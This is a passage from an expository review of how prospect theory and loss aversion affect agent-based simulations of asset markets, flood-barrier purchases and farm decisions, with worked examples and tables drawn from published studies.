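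An agent can't track thousands of opponents, so a further simplification becomes reasonable. *Mean Field Games in Nudge Systems for Societal Networks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2015) simulates households that earn lottery tickets for using less electricity at peak times. Each household treats the others' behaviour as a fixed distribution and picks its best reply, and the model is in equilibrium when those replies reproduce the distribution. The households have an S-shaped utility like the value function, but the proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't depend on the curve's shape. Because each household treats the others' behaviour as fixed, the modeller can use the six-step procedure again, taking the probabilities from that distribution.

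## What the rule changes in simulated asset markets

Since 1926, American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation, and short-term government debt has returned less than 1%. Economists have trouble explaining with expected utility why anyone holds the debt. They measure dislike of risk with a coefficient that equals 1 for a logarithmic utility function. Mehra and Prescott calculated in 1985 that it would have to exceed 30 to account for the gap. Someone with a coefficient of 30 would accept a certain 51,209 in place of an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. Economists call this problem the equity premium puzzle, and loss aversion is one proposed answer.

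### One investor choosing between shares and bonds

Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, asked how often an investor with the 1992 parameters would have to evaluate a portfolio to find shares and bonds equally attractive. Using monthly American returns from 1926 to 1990, they drew 10,000 returns at random for each evaluation period from 1 to 18 months, ranked them, and scored them with the value function and decision weights.

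The simulated investor valued shares and five-year bonds equally when evaluating the portfolio every 11 to 12 months. Comparing shares with treasury bills, or correcting for inflation, gave evaluation periods between 9 and 12 months. A year is plausible because people file taxes and receive their fullest investment reports annually. An investor who evaluates once a year would put about half the portfolio in shares, close to what members of the main American university pension plan chose. Benartzi and Thaler (1995) reached the same conclusion in the published version.

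Loss aversion accounts for most of the length of the evaluation period, which falls to 10 months without decision weights and to 8 if the value function is also made straight-line. The period is therefore sensitive to $\lambda$. By the bell-curve formula for the evaluation period, lowering $\lambda$ from 2.25 to 1.955, the average in the largest later review, would shorten the 8 months to about five and a half, and a $\lambda$ of 1.7 would shorten them to about three and a half. The close match with the calendar year depends partly on the 1992 estimate of $\lambda$.

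The same method shows how large a premium an investor would demand at other evaluation periods.

| Evaluation period | Yearly premium at which shares and bonds score the same |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5% |
| 2 years | 4.65% |
| 5 years | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 2.0% |
| 20 years | 1.4% |

One objection is that pension funds and endowments own much of the stock market, and a fund that expects to exist for a century has no reason to fear a bad year. Benartzi and Thaler reply that the fund's manager does, because the manager has to report results regularly and doesn't expect to hold the job for long. This is plausible, but it means that $\lambda$ partly describes career incentives, so modellers simulating institutions shouldn't assume that a laboratory estimate applies.

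### An economy of loss-averse investors

Benartzi and Thaler took historical returns as given, whereas Barberis, Huang and Santos (2001), in *Prospect Theory and Asset Prices*, built an economy in which investors' preferences determine returns. The investors are identical, live forever, and get utility from consumption plus a score for each year's gain or loss on their shares. The reference point is the value of the shares at the start of the year plus interest at the safe rate. If the shares were worth 100 and the safe rate is 5%, a final value of 120 counts as a gain of 15 and a final value of 100 as a loss of 5. The score is linear in gains and in losses, with ordinary probabilities and a $\lambda$ of 2.25.

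Their main addition is to make loss aversion depend on earlier gains and losses. Each investor remembers an older price, the benchmark, which follows the market slowly. Suppose that losses normally count double ($\lambda = 2$), the safe rate is zero, and shares now worth 100 have a benchmark of 90. If the shares fall to 80, the first 10 of the loss counts once because it uses up earlier gains, and the second 10 counts double. The total is −30, compared with −40 for an investor without the earlier gains. After earlier losses, $\lambda$ rises. If the benchmark is 110 and this effect is set to a moderate strength, a fall from 100 to 90 scores −23 instead of −20.

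The rule creates a feedback loop. A good dividend raises the share price, and because that gain would cushion later losses, investors fear them less. They then accept a lower return on shares, which pushes the price up again. Bad dividends work the same way in reverse. Barberis and colleagues simulated 50,000 periods and compared the results with American data from 1926 to 1995.

| Version of the economy | Average yearly premium on shares | Volatility of the premium |
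|---|---|---|
| Investors care only about consumption | −0.65% | 12.0% |
| Fixed $\lambda$ of 2.25 | 2.17% | 12.0% |
| $\lambda$ varies a little with past results, average 2.25 | 2.62% | 20.9% |
| $\lambda$ varies a lot with past results, average 3.5 | 5.02% | 23.8% |
| American data | 6.03% | 20.0% |

Volatility here is the standard deviation of yearly values. A fixed loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ raises the premium but leaves volatility at 12%, the same as that of the dividends. The volatility above 12% comes entirely from changes in loss aversion, so a modeller who gives each agent a constant $\lambda$ needs another source of realistic price swings.

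The premium also depends on the evaluation period. In the version with strongly varying loss aversion, evaluating every six months raises it from 5.02% to 7.63%, and evaluating every two years lowers it to 2.85%. Cutting the basic $\lambda$ from 2.25 to 1.5 matters less and leaves the premium at 3.8%, because earlier losses still increase loss aversion.

The economy differs from the data in several other ways. Its safe interest rate is 3.79%, against 0.58% in the data. Its ratio of share prices to dividends varies less than half as much as the real one. Its investors expect low returns after prices have risen. In one survey that Barberis and colleagues cite, investors expected high returns at market peaks, while another survey found no clear pattern.

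The 1992 prospect-theory curve is convex over losses, so an agent that has lost 1,000 and still measures outcomes from its starting point will gamble to recover the loss. In the economy modeled by Barberis and colleagues, however, investors become more cautious after a loss. The model relies on experiments that Thaler and Johnson published in 1990, in which students took more risk after winning and less after losing, except when a bet offered a good chance of breaking even. Whether the agent evaluates a new gamble together with the old loss or separately is a framing choice, and it determines whether simulated investors take more or less risk after the market falls.

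### Why the power curve leads to unlimited positions

In the economy just described, the share price limits demand by adjusting until investors want to own exactly the shares that exist. When an agent takes the price as given, no such adjustment limits its demand.

Let $y$ be the profit on one share beyond what the same money would earn in the safe asset, and let the safe return be the reference point. An agent with $N$ shares gains or loses $Ny$. If the exponents for gains and losses are equal, the total is

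$$V(Ny) = N^{\alpha}\, V(y).$$

Decision weights don't change this, because they depend on probabilities and ranks, which are the same for one share and a thousand. Doubling the position multiplies the score by $2^{0.88} = 1.84$, whether the score is positive or negative. As in the earlier example without decision weights, the agent buys either nothing or all it can. It buys when $V(y)$ is positive, that is, when

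$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i^{+}\, y_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{-}\, (-y_j)^{\alpha}} > \lambda,$$

where the top line adds up the weighted gains and the bottom line the weighted losses.

A problem is ill-posed if it has no finite answer. Jin and Zhou (2007), in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time*, point out that prospect-theory models, unlike conventional expected-utility models, easily become ill-posed if their parts don't fit together. *Portfolio Choice Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* introduces a measure of loss aversion for very large payoffs and shows that it is critical to whether the problem has a finite answer. Bernard and Ghossoub (2010), in *Static Portfolio Choice under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, derive the best holding of a single risky asset, "when it exists", as a function of a generalised Omega measure, which is related to the ratio above.

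A different reference point removes the problem only for some shares. The safe asset might leave the agent 50 above its reference, perhaps because the agent counts interest as a gain, or 50 below, because the agent has set itself a target. The table gives the best position in each case under the 1992 value function with unweighted probabilities, for shares that are equally likely to rise or fall.

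| Safe outcome | Share that gains 2 or loses 1 | Share that gains 3 or loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 above the reference | About 50 shares | No limit |
| At the reference | None | No limit |
| 50 below the reference | About 42 shares | No limit |

In the top row, the agent buys almost enough shares for their worst result to use up its 50 of interest. In the bottom row, it gambles to reach its target. But the fixed 50 matters less as a position grows, so for the better share the sign of $V(y)$ again determines the agent's choice, and it never stops buying.

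Modellers have several ways to force a finite answer.

- **Limits on wealth, borrowing or order size.** The limit then sets the size of every trade.
- **A term for consumption or total wealth.** The economy of Barberis and colleagues has one. A concave utility of wealth eventually outweighs the gain in the score, and its weight relative to the score becomes a new parameter. They had no strong view about its value and reported results for a range.
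- **A straight-line score with a penalty.** For the share that gains 3 or loses 1, each share adds 0.375 to a straight-line score. If the modeller subtracts $0.0005N^2$, the agent stops at 375 shares. If the penalty is half as large, it stops at 750.
- **A different curve for large losses.** The economist Francisco Gomes replaced the convex part of the curve with a concave one beyond a certain loss. An exponential curve also produces finite positions in many cases.

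Each of these adds a parameter that affects trade sizes more than $\lambda$ does. A paper that reports $\lambda$ to two decimals and mentions its borrowing limit only in passing therefore gives more detail on the less influential parameter.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

Private investors tend to sell shares that have gone up since they bought them and keep those that have gone down. Terrance Odean documented this disposition effect in the accounts of 10,000 American households between 1987 and 1993. On days when they sold something, the households sold 14.8% of the holdings that showed a gain and 9.8% of those that showed a loss. Researchers have linked this habit to momentum, the tendency of recent price trends to continue.

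Good information, taxes and rebalancing don't explain why the households sold winners and kept losers. If they had sold on good information, the winners they sold should have done badly afterwards, but those winners beat the losers they kept by 3.4% over the next year. Taxes give a reason to sell losers, because the losses offset taxable gains. Rebalancing would mean trimming a holding that has grown too large, but the tendency to sell winners stays strong among sales of entire holdings.

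Prospect theory appears to explain why investors sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. An investor who measures from the purchase price is on the concave part of the curve after a rise, so they avoid risk and sell. After a fall they are on the convex part, so they hold in the hope of recovering the loss. The earlier example of a share bought at 300 followed this pattern, but the scores for selling and holding differed by less than a point, and the investor expected no further rise on average.

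An investor with those expectations would never have bought the share. Barberis and Xiong (2009), in *What Drives the Disposition Effect*, included the decision to buy in the calculation and found that the rule often predicts the opposite of the disposition effect. In their simplest case, a share costs 40 dollars and has an equal chance of rising 25% or falling 15% in each half of the year. The investor starts with 40 dollars, can borrow without interest, can't end the year with negative wealth, and scores the whole year's profit on the 1992 curve with ordinary probabilities. The best plan is as follows.

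| Moment | Shares held | Profit so far | Possible profit at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0 | 0 | |
| After a rise | 5.05 | +39.9 | +102.7 or +1.6 |
| After a fall | 3.06 | −24.3 | +1.6 or −40 |

The investor buys more after a rise and sells after a fall. With an exponent of 0.88, the value function is almost straight over gains, so after a rise the investor adds shares until a bad second half-year would use up nearly all the profit. After a fall, the investor holds just enough shares to break even if the second half-year goes well. Loss aversion makes the position after a rise larger than the position after a fall. A loss-averse investor buys only shares that can rise by substantially more than they can fall, so the profit after a good first half-year is larger than the loss after a bad one. It therefore takes more shares to risk that profit than to recover that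 loss.

Barberis and Xiong simulated 10,000 investors with four shares each, varying the expected return and the number of times a year the investors could trade. The investors bought shares in 33 of the combinations. The disposition effect appeared in 11 of these and its opposite in the other 22. It appeared mostly when investors could trade often and the expected return was only slightly above the safe rate. With twelve trading dates and an expected return of 5%, the investors sold 59% of gains and 45% of losses. With an expected return of 10%, they sold 36% of gains and 69% of losses.

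The two-period result also depends on the parameters. For an expected return of 10%, it changes to a disposition effect once the exponent drops below 0.77, and the averages from later studies, 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, are both lower than that. But a lower $\lambda$ makes the disposition effect less likely, because the investor starts with a larger borrowed position and has to sell after a fall to keep wealth from turning negative. Later estimates of $\lambda$ are also lower than the 1992 figure, so updating both parameters has opposing effects, and a modeller would have to run the simulation to see which is larger.

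The disposition effect appears more reliably when the investor scores gains and losses only on selling. In a second version of their model, Barberis and Xiong let the investor feel a gain or loss only on the shares sold. Two small gains score higher than one large gain of the same total, so the investor sells some shares after a rise to enjoy part of the profit early. With an expected return of 9%, the investor buys 3.4 shares, cuts the holding to 2.6 after a rise, and keeps all 3.4 after a fall. The effect still reverses at expected returns of 12% and above.

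A simulated trader that scores its whole account every period may sell losing assets before winning ones, and the modeller should check for this before describing the agents as realistic. Scoring each asset when it is sold helps, but the program must then store the purchase price of every holding and treat paper profits differently from realised ones.

### Markets with many traders

In an agent-based market, the price comes from the orders that separate traders place. De Castro and colleagues tested their prospect-theory trader in a market with a market maker, who stands ready to trade at 0.5% above or below the previous day's price. They compared this with a second market that had the same market maker and a trader who followed a moving average of past prices. For each of 20 large companies and each year from 1994 to 2013, a search program chose the order sizes that brought the simulated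 prices closest to the real ones. The prospect-theory market came closer than the moving-average market in 288 of the 400 cases (72%).

If the simulated trader has enough shares to sell, it always buys or sells the maximum, except in an exact tie. This is because its gain or loss is proportional to $N$, the number of shares it would own after the order, so the scores for buying, holding and selling differ only by the factor $N^{\alpha}$. This variant of prospect theory also makes the trader behave as if price changes were about 28% more variable than it forecasts, if the weighting parameter is 0.61. With the 1992 parameters, it buys only when it expects the price to rise by more than roughly 0.4 of a day's standard deviation, which is 0.8% by the next day for a share with a daily standard deviation of 2%. If it expects a smaller rise, it sells.

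The natural comparison would have been the same trader without loss aversion or curvature, which would buy on any expected rise. The moving-average trader is a poor substitute because it differs in its forecasts as well as in its attitude to losses. The 72% shows that one trading rule tracked prices better than another, but $\lambda$ may have had little to do with it. The test is also weak evidence about how the simulated prices behave, because trades can happen only within 0.5% of the previous day's price, so this market cannot produce a crash of its own.

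The project began with de Castro and Parsons's suspicion that psychological biases take over when markets are turbulent. Their paper *Towards modeling securities markets as a society of heterogeneous trading agents* had simulated the price of Intel shares from 2003 to 2011 with traders that did not use prospect theory. The average error was 390 in the four most volatile years and 315 in the five calmer ones. This was weak evidence, since 2008, the most volatile year, had the second-smallest error. The later test adds little support. The prospect-theory trader won 75% of the volatile cases and 71% of the calm ones, a difference that chance could easily produce with only 80 volatile cases.

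Pruna, Polukarov and Jennings (2019), in *Loss aversion in an agent-based asset pricing model*, isolated the effect of loss aversion by adding it to an established model of a market whose traders switch between strategies. The version with loss aversion matched real price series more closely than the original.

Loss aversion can affect prices in a simulated asset market by changing how traders judge their strategies. Suppose that over four periods a trend-following strategy earns +6, −4, +6 and −4, while a steadier strategy earns 1 each time. Both earn 4 in total, so traders who compare only profits divide evenly between them. If traders instead count gains at face value and multiply losses by a $\lambda$ of 2.25, the first strategy scores −6 and the second 4. Under the logit rule with a choice sensitivity of 0.2, only 12% of traders then choose the trend-following strategy. Volatile strategies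 therefore lose followers even when they are just as profitable, and they lose them fastest right after a bad period. This can stabilize or destabilize prices, depending on which strategy was holding them steady at the time.

The simulated prices of Pruna and colleagues share many features with real ones. Returns are close to unpredictable from one period to the next, extreme moves are more common than a bell curve predicts, and volatile periods cluster together. Trading volume moves with volatility, and gains and losses follow different patterns. These are features of the complete model, though, and it improves on the original in overall fit to the data. Loss aversion also adds a parameter to adjust, which tends to improve any model's fit.

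They also found that the loss-averse traders tended to be driven out of the market, and that how long this took depended on the size of $\lambda$. This result bears on the argument, which Tversky and Kahneman rejected, that only rational behaviour survives competition. If real investors resemble these traders, loss aversion can keep affecting prices only if new loss-averse investors keep arriving, so a modeller studying its long-run effect has to decide how many arrive.

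## What the rule changes for simulated households and farms

A share can rise or fall, so loss aversion affects nearly every decision in a simulated market. Households and farmers often choose between two costs instead, such as the price of a flood barrier and the damage it would prevent. Prospect theory can still change what they choose, but the loss-aversion coefficient may not contribute to that change.

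### Flood barriers in Rotterdam

Haer, Botzen and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating Household Risk Mitigation Behavior in Flood Risk Analysis*, simulated households in Heijplaat, a Rotterdam neighbourhood outside the city's flood embankments. The simulation covered 100 years in monthly steps, with the sea rising 10.5 millimetres a year and floods striking at random. A household could buy flood insurance, cancel it in any month, or install water barriers. Barriers last about 20 years and cut flood damage by 70%, but they do nothing once the water is more than a metre deep. Their cost depends on how many metres the household has to protect.

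Each year, an insurer sets the premium by dividing the neighbourhood's expected annual damage among the households. Households pay the first 10% of any damage themselves. In half of the experiments, the insurer also gives a discount to insured households that install barriers. The discount equals the average damage per household that barriers would prevent if everyone had them.

Every household in a run follows the same rule. Under expected utility, it maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, which the model equates with the value of its house. Under prospect theory, it measures gains and losses relative to its initial wealth, using parameters that the program draws from normal distributions.

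| Parameter | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ | 2.25 | 1 |
| Exponent | 0.88 | 0.065 |
| Weighting parameter | 0.69 | 0.025 |

The third rule adds changing beliefs about flood risk to prospect theory. A household may think a flood is up to ten times more or less likely than it is. Its estimate rises sharply after a flood, falls back gradually over four to six years, and responds to neighbours and the news.

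Haer and colleagues ran each rule 100 times with the discount and 100 times without it. They compared the expected annual damage in 2100 with the damage in a scenario where nobody installs barriers. Expected-utility households without the discount reduced the damage by 19%. In every other case the reduction was between 41% and 56%. The discount cut the remaining damage to expected-utility households by 29%, for a total reduction of about 42%. It therefore moved them into the range of the prospect-theory households without changing their preferences.

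### Which part of the rule bought the barriers

In this model, the price of a barrier, an insurance premium, the damage that remains behind a barrier, and the full damage without one are all losses from initial wealth. *Corrigendum: Integrating Behavioral Theories in Agent-Based Models*, a review of drought simulations, applies the same scheme to farmers. A farmer who invests loses the cost, plus any remaining damage in a drought. A farmer who doesn't invest loses the full damage in a drought and nothing otherwise. No option can end in a gain, so $\lambda$ cancels, as it did in the earlier insurance example.

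Haer and colleagues varied $\lambda$ widely between households, but without the discount this variation can't have changed the decision of any household with a positive $\lambda$. The normal distribution also gives about 1.2% of households a negative $\lambda$. Unless the program excludes them, those households prefer larger losses to smaller ones. With the discount, $\lambda$ can matter for some households with a positive $\lambda$. If the discount is larger than the yearly cost of the barrier, a household ends a year without floods slightly better off, so the option has both possible gains and possible losses.

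The extra barriers must therefore come from the curvature, the decision weights or the reference point. Suppose a house is worth 200,000 and faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that causes 20,000 of damage, or 6,000 with a barrier. The table shows the most the household would pay for the barrier each year under several versions of the rule, using cumulative decision weights.

| Version of the rule | Most the household will pay a year |
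|---|---|
| Prospect theory with the mean parameters | 321 |
| The same with $\lambda = 1$ | 321 |
| The same with an exponent of 1 | 555 |
| The same with ordinary probabilities | 66 |
| Ordinary probabilities and an exponent of 1 | 140 |
| Expected utility with a logarithm | 150 |

Probability weighting accounts for all of the additional demand, which Haer and colleagues also attribute to the overweighting of unlikely floods. A 1% flood gets a weight of about 0.04, so the household behaves as if the flood were four times as likely. Curvature reduces demand, as it did for flood insurance. With the value function but without the weights, the prospect-theory households would probably have bought fewer barriers than the conventional ones.

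The result therefore depends on the weight given to very unlikely events, for which the formula is supported by little data. The effect also shrinks as floods become more common. With a 10% chance of the same flood, the prospect-theory household pays up to 1,730 and the expected-utility household up to 1,490, a difference of about 16%. For the rarer flood, the prospect-theory household pays up to 321, more than twice the other household's 150.

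The number of flood sizes in the model can also affect households' decisions, because the drought review's version of the rule weights each event separately, as the 1979 theory does. If a modeller splits one flood with a 1% probability into two equally damaging floods with 0.5% each, the total weight rises from 0.040 to 0.050, so a more detailed set of flood maps would make households more willing to protect themselves.

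The version with changing beliefs gives the most lifelike pattern over time. Few households install barriers before a flood, many do so just after one, and a second flood soon afterwards leads few more to install them. German records from 1980 to 2011 show the same sequence. The changing beliefs produce this pattern, and the value function has no obvious part in it. Expected-utility households with the same changing beliefs would probably also install barriers after a flood, but Haer and colleagues did not test that combination.

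In their experiments with the beliefs, flood damage first fell and then rose as neighbours talked more. Conversation spreads accurate information, but in years without floods it also spreads a growing impression that there is little to worry about.

### Farmers who score their past incomes

FARMIND, a farm simulation from ETH Zurich, uses the value function to score a farmer's past incomes rather than to rank the available options. Each simulated farmer scores its past incomes against a reference income, and the sign of the total determines whether it is satisfied. *Bridging behavioural factors and standard bio-economic modelling in an agent-based modelling framework* (2022) describes the model as a combination of cumulative prospect theory, social interaction and conventional optimisation of farm production.

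The design resembles Consumat, a psychological framework that the drought review explains in detail. A satisfied agent repeats what it did before if it is confident and copies a similar agent if it is uncertain. A dissatisfied agent compares all its options if it is confident and looks at how comparable agents are doing if it is uncertain. According to the notes to FARMIND's published code (ETH Zurich, 2020), satisfaction and uncertainty together select a strategy, which determines the activities the farmer considers. A standard optimisation program then picks the best of these activities.

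The 2022 article applied this design to weed control and showed that social networks and differences in how farmers make decisions affect mechanical weeding and herbicide use. A small difference in $\lambda$ can determine whether a farmer counts as satisfied.

Take a farmer whose income was 10 above the reference in two years and 10 below it in a third. If the years count equally and gains and losses have the same exponent, the farmer's total is

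$$S = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(10^{\alpha} + 10^{\alpha} - \lambda\, 10^{\alpha}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(2 - \lambda)\,10^{\alpha}.$$

The farmer is satisfied only if $\lambda$ is below 2, regardless of the exponent or the unit of money. That threshold lies inside the meta-analytic interval for the average $\lambda$, 1.820 to 2.102. With the later average of 1.955, the farmer is satisfied and carries on as before or copies a neighbour. With the 1992 value of 2.25, the same farmer is dissatisfied and starts looking for something else, although its average income is above the reference in both cases.

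Adding decision weights lowers the threshold for $\lambda$. If the farmer treats the three years as equally likely outcomes and applies the 1992 weights, the two good years together get a weight of 0.513 and the bad year gets 0.349, so the farmer is satisfied only if $\lambda$ is below 1.47. European farmers' average $\lambda$ of 1.84 falls between the two thresholds, so switching from equal weights to decision weights changes the typical farmer in this example from satisfied to not satisfied.

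The reference income has an even larger effect. If a farmer's three incomes are 110, 110 and 90, raising the reference from 100 to 105 reduces the gain in each good year from 10 to 5 and increases the loss in the bad year from 10 to 15. With an exponent of 0.88, the farmer is then satisfied only if $\lambda$ is below 0.76, which rules out most people in farm surveys. A modeller who measures $\lambda$ carefully but guesses the reference income is therefore guessing the number that affects the result more.

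### Profit maximisers and reluctant farmers

Later studies with FARMIND compared its farmers with ones that only maximise income. *Quantifying the importance of farmers' behavioral factors in ex-ante assessments of policies* (Huber, Kreft and colleagues, 2024) simulates two Swiss policies that pay farmers for results. One rewards cuts in greenhouse gas emissions and the other supports precision technology. Uptake of the new practices was 20% to 70% lower when the simulated farmers had the attitudes measured in surveys than when they only maximised income. Social influence raised uptake by up to 40%.

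Agroscope's *How Voluntary Climate Protection Measures Can Be Successful* (2025) gives results for a scheme that lets farmers sell carbon credits if they use a feed additive or replace bought-in feed with home-grown legumes. The study used data on 49 dairy and beef farmers in the canton of Zurich. The scheme had its largest effect at a price of 150 Swiss francs per tonne.

| Behaviour of the simulated farmers | Largest cut in emissions |
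|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 24% |
| Reluctant to change | 7% |
| Imitate successful colleagues | 19% |

Reluctance to change removes about 70% of the effect. In this study, it means sticking with familiar practices regardless of what colleagues do or what would be most profitable. Kreft (2022), in *Behavioural Economics of Climate Change Mitigation in Swiss Agriculture*, used the same farms and found that reluctance substantially lowered the cut in emissions whether the government paid for particular actions or for results. In *A behavioural agent-based modelling approach for the ex-ante assessment of policies*, which covers precision agriculture, farmers' perceptions of costs and benefits reduced the potential nitrogen savings by about 20%.

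These figures don't isolate the effect of loss aversion. FARMIND combines prospect theory with habits, personal preferences and social networks, any of which can keep a farmer from adopting a profitable practice. The figures also come from comparing two simulations, so the 70% gap shows how much the assumptions matter, but only data on real uptake can show which assumptions are better.

### Crops on the Argentine pampas

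In *Agricultural Decision Making in the Argentine Pampas*, Podestá, Weber and colleagues compared expected utility and prospect theory as decision rules for the same farm. They used daily weather records from 1931 to 2003 for Pergamino, a farming district in central-eastern Argentina, and crop-growth models to calculate what 64 combinations of crop, seed, planting date, fertiliser and soil conditions would have yielded in each season. For each rule, a program then searched for the division of a 600-hectare farm among these combinations that scored highest.

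The landowner follows a crop rotation to protect the soil, so maize, soybean, and wheat followed by soybean must each cover between 25% and 45% of the land. With expected utility, the best plan was always 45% soybean, 25% maize, and 30% wheat followed by soybean, whatever the owner's wealth and dislike of risk. Prospect theory gave much the same plan, with small differences between varieties. The rotation left so little freedom that the owner's preferences barely mattered.

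A tenant rents land for one year and can plant any crop. Maize earns too little to consider, which leaves two realistic choices.

| Crop | Average profit per hectare | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat followed by soybean | 77.6 dollars | 122.0 dollars |
| Soybean alone | 69.4 dollars | 89.0 dollars |

A tenant who cares only about average profit plants wheat followed by soybean on all the land. One with logarithmic utility and a starting wealth of 1,000 dollars per hectare does so on about three quarters of it. A prospect-theory tenant with the 1992 parameters, whose reference point is the 20 dollars per hectare that the money would have earned in a bank, plants soybean alone on most of the land.

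In this problem $\lambda$ does matter, because either crop can earn more or less than the bank. If profits follow a bell curve and the value function is a straight line on each side of the reference, a tenant who must plant only one of the two prefers wheat followed by soybean when $\lambda$ is below about 1.9 and soybean alone when it is higher. This threshold also lies inside the meta-analytic interval. If every tenant in a simulated district has the average $\lambda$, the whole district could therefore switch crops when a new review of laboratory experiments changes the estimate of that average.

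Podestá and colleagues varied the reference, the exponent and $\lambda$ in combination, and found that $\lambda$ encouraged cautious planting much more than the exponent did. The reference could instead encourage risk. With a reference of 80 dollars and no loss aversion, most seasons count as losses, so the tenant takes risks to escape them and plants the whole farm with wheat followed by soybean, as would a tenant who only maximises average profit.

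They left out decision weights, reasoning that equally probable seasons all get the same weight and that a constant can't affect which plan is best. That is correct if the weight depends only on the probability, but in cumulative prospect theory it also depends on the outcome's rank, as in the die game. With the 1992 parameters, the worst of 70 equally likely seasons would get a weight of about 0.050 instead of 0.014. Including rank-dependent weights would probably have made the tenant more cautious about a crop with some very bad years, though the best years would gain weight as well.

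### Different rules with the same total

A modeller usually has data on a total, such as the share of houses with flood barriers, and adjusts the agents until the simulation reproduces it. Several rules may reproduce the same total. The household in the earlier example pays up to 321 a year for a barrier against a 1% flood. An expected-utility household pays the same if it believes the flood is 2.14 times as likely as it really is. So does an expected-utility household with correct beliefs and a risk-aversion coefficient of 12, although Podestá and colleagues cite a classification that calls a coefficient of 4 "extremely risk averse". If barriers cost 250 a year, all three households buy one, so a modeller cannot use purchase records from that neighbourhood to distinguish them.

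They differ in a neighbourhood where the same flood has a 10% chance each year.

| Household | Most it pays, 1% flood | Most it pays, 10% flood |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, mean parameters | 320 | 1,730 |
| Logarithmic utility, believes floods are 2.14 times as likely | 320 | 3,160 |
| Expected utility, risk-aversion coefficient of 12 | 320 | 2,850 |

At a price of 2,000 a year, the prospect-theory household refuses and the other two buy. A planner who fitted the wrong rule to the first neighbourhood would be badly wrong about the second, or about the first after decades of rising seas.

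A rule can also match a total without scoring any options. *AgentHomeID* (2026) simulates how building owners decide to refurbish their homes. In each period, every owner checks the building and may refurbish only if there is a trigger. A random draw then cancels some projects to represent outside obstacles such as a shortage of workers. Suppose that 4% of owners meet a trigger each year and the draw cancels half of their projects. Then 2% refurbish, and a modeller could get the same 2% from owners with a value function by adjusting their reference point or choice sensitivity $\phi$. The two groups would still react differently to a subsidy, because it changes the scores but not the random draw.

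When a paper reports that prospect theory fits better, it therefore matters which rule it was compared with. *Integrating irrational behavior into flood risk models* simulated British households under Flood Re, a scheme meant to keep flood insurance affordable. Prospect-theory households behaved more like real ones than did households that compared only average costs. This result is a reason to reject the average-cost rule, but it provides little evidence about expected utility with mistaken beliefs and doesn't identify which part of prospect theory improved the fit. The drought review raises a similar objection to two farm models whose psychological rules outperformed a fully rational one. Neither model included subjective expected utility, in which farmers maximise utility but may misjudge the probabilities.

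Data on individuals rule out more decision rules than totals do. In Chen and colleagues' household simulation, financial stress built up first among people with average wages and heavy debts. A modeller could compare a pattern like this with records of who falls behind on loans, whereas many rules would reproduce the total number of households in arrears.

### Taking the rule apart

The examples above suggest a way to check whether the value function causes a simulated result and, if so, which part of the function does.

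1. Run the full rule and record the result of interest, such as expected flood damage in 2100.
2. Set $\lambda$ to 1 and leave everything else alone. If no option can end in a gain and agents always pick the highest score, the result has to stay exactly the same, so any change points to an error in the program.
3. Restore $\lambda$ and set both exponents to 1.
4. Restore the exponents and replace the decision weights with ordinary probabilities.
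5. Run the remaining combinations, because the effects don't add up. For the barrier, removing the weights lowers the payment by 255 and removing the curvature raises it by 234. Adding the two changes to 321 gives 300, but the household without either part pays only 140.
6. Move the reference point to other plausible levels, such as last year's income, the income of neighbours, or what the agent would earn by renting out the land.
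7. Give the agents expected utility, and search for the beliefs and risk aversion that come closest to the original result.
8. Fit every surviving rule to one pattern in the data and compare their predictions for another.

Switching each of the three parts on or off gives eight versions. At 100 runs each, as in the Rotterdam study, that makes 800 runs, which take little work compared with building the model. If choices are noisy, the modeller should convert the scores to money before applying the logit rule, so that switching off $\lambda$ or the curvature doesn't also change the noise.

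The seventh step often fails to show that prospect theory is necessary. In the Rotterdam case, the data can't easily settle whether it is, since large floods are rare and Haer and colleagues had little information to calibrate any of their rules. The eighth step is then the only real test. One could fit the rules to barrier purchases in a period without floods and check their predictions for purchases after a flood, or fit them to one neighbourhood and predict another. For farms there is at least good evidence from gambles. Rommel (2022) reports that cumulative prospect theory best described the risk preferences of 1,430 participants in eleven European farming systems. Such an experiment can supply $\lambda$ and the exponents, but not the income that a farmer regards as normal.

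There seems to be no count of how many published models go through these steps. The nearest figures come from Will, Bartkowski and colleagues (2024), who searched for agent-based models of farming that used interviews or surveys in *From primary data to formalized decision-making*. They found 73 publications, of which only 13 both made clear how the answers became decision rules and gave enough detail on how the researchers collected and translated the data. If readers can't tell where a rule came from, they have little chance of finding out which part of it matters. The drought review found that modellers often check their results against aggregate figures such as average yields or river flow, which can't show how individual farmers differ.

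Comparing whole rules is more common. Haer and colleagues did this, as did Gazzotti, Ricart and colleagues (2024) in *Modeling heterogeneous farmers' response to climate change via agent-based simulation*, a study of irrigation and crop choice in northern Italy whose preliminary results differed notably between the decision models. The parameter sweeps in the Rotterdam article covered conversation, news coverage and the memory of floods, but not $\lambda$, the exponent or the weighting parameter. Podestá and colleagues came closest to the full procedure, since they varied $\lambda$, the exponent and the reference and included expected utility with a wide range of parameters. However, they did not compare the rules with observed planting decisions, so they could show where the rules disagree but not which one farmers follow. De Ruig, Haer and colleagues (2023) added benchmark and sensitivity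 analyses to a later model of flood insurance, and report that its behavioural part matches empirical data.

Outsiders can check some of these models themselves. ETH Zurich has published the FARMIND code with a description of the model and a detailed sensitivity analysis, and its *FARMIND AgroCO2ncept* contains the files needed to repeat the Swiss climate studies. A public catalogue of agent-based models has an entry for Haer and colleagues' Rotterdam model that reads "Model code not found", so anyone who wants to run that simulation without probability weighting would have to rebuild it from the published description.

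## How well the rule predicts people's choices

Researchers can rarely tell from records of flood barriers and harvests which rule a household or farmer follows, so most evidence about the value function comes from people choosing between gambles. Experiments have tested whether the choice patterns reported in 1979 recur, whether the fitted formula predicts new choices, and whether another rule predicts them better. The patterns can recur even if the formula predicts new choices poorly, and another rule can be more accurate even if the formula predicts them well.

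### Repeating the 1979 problems

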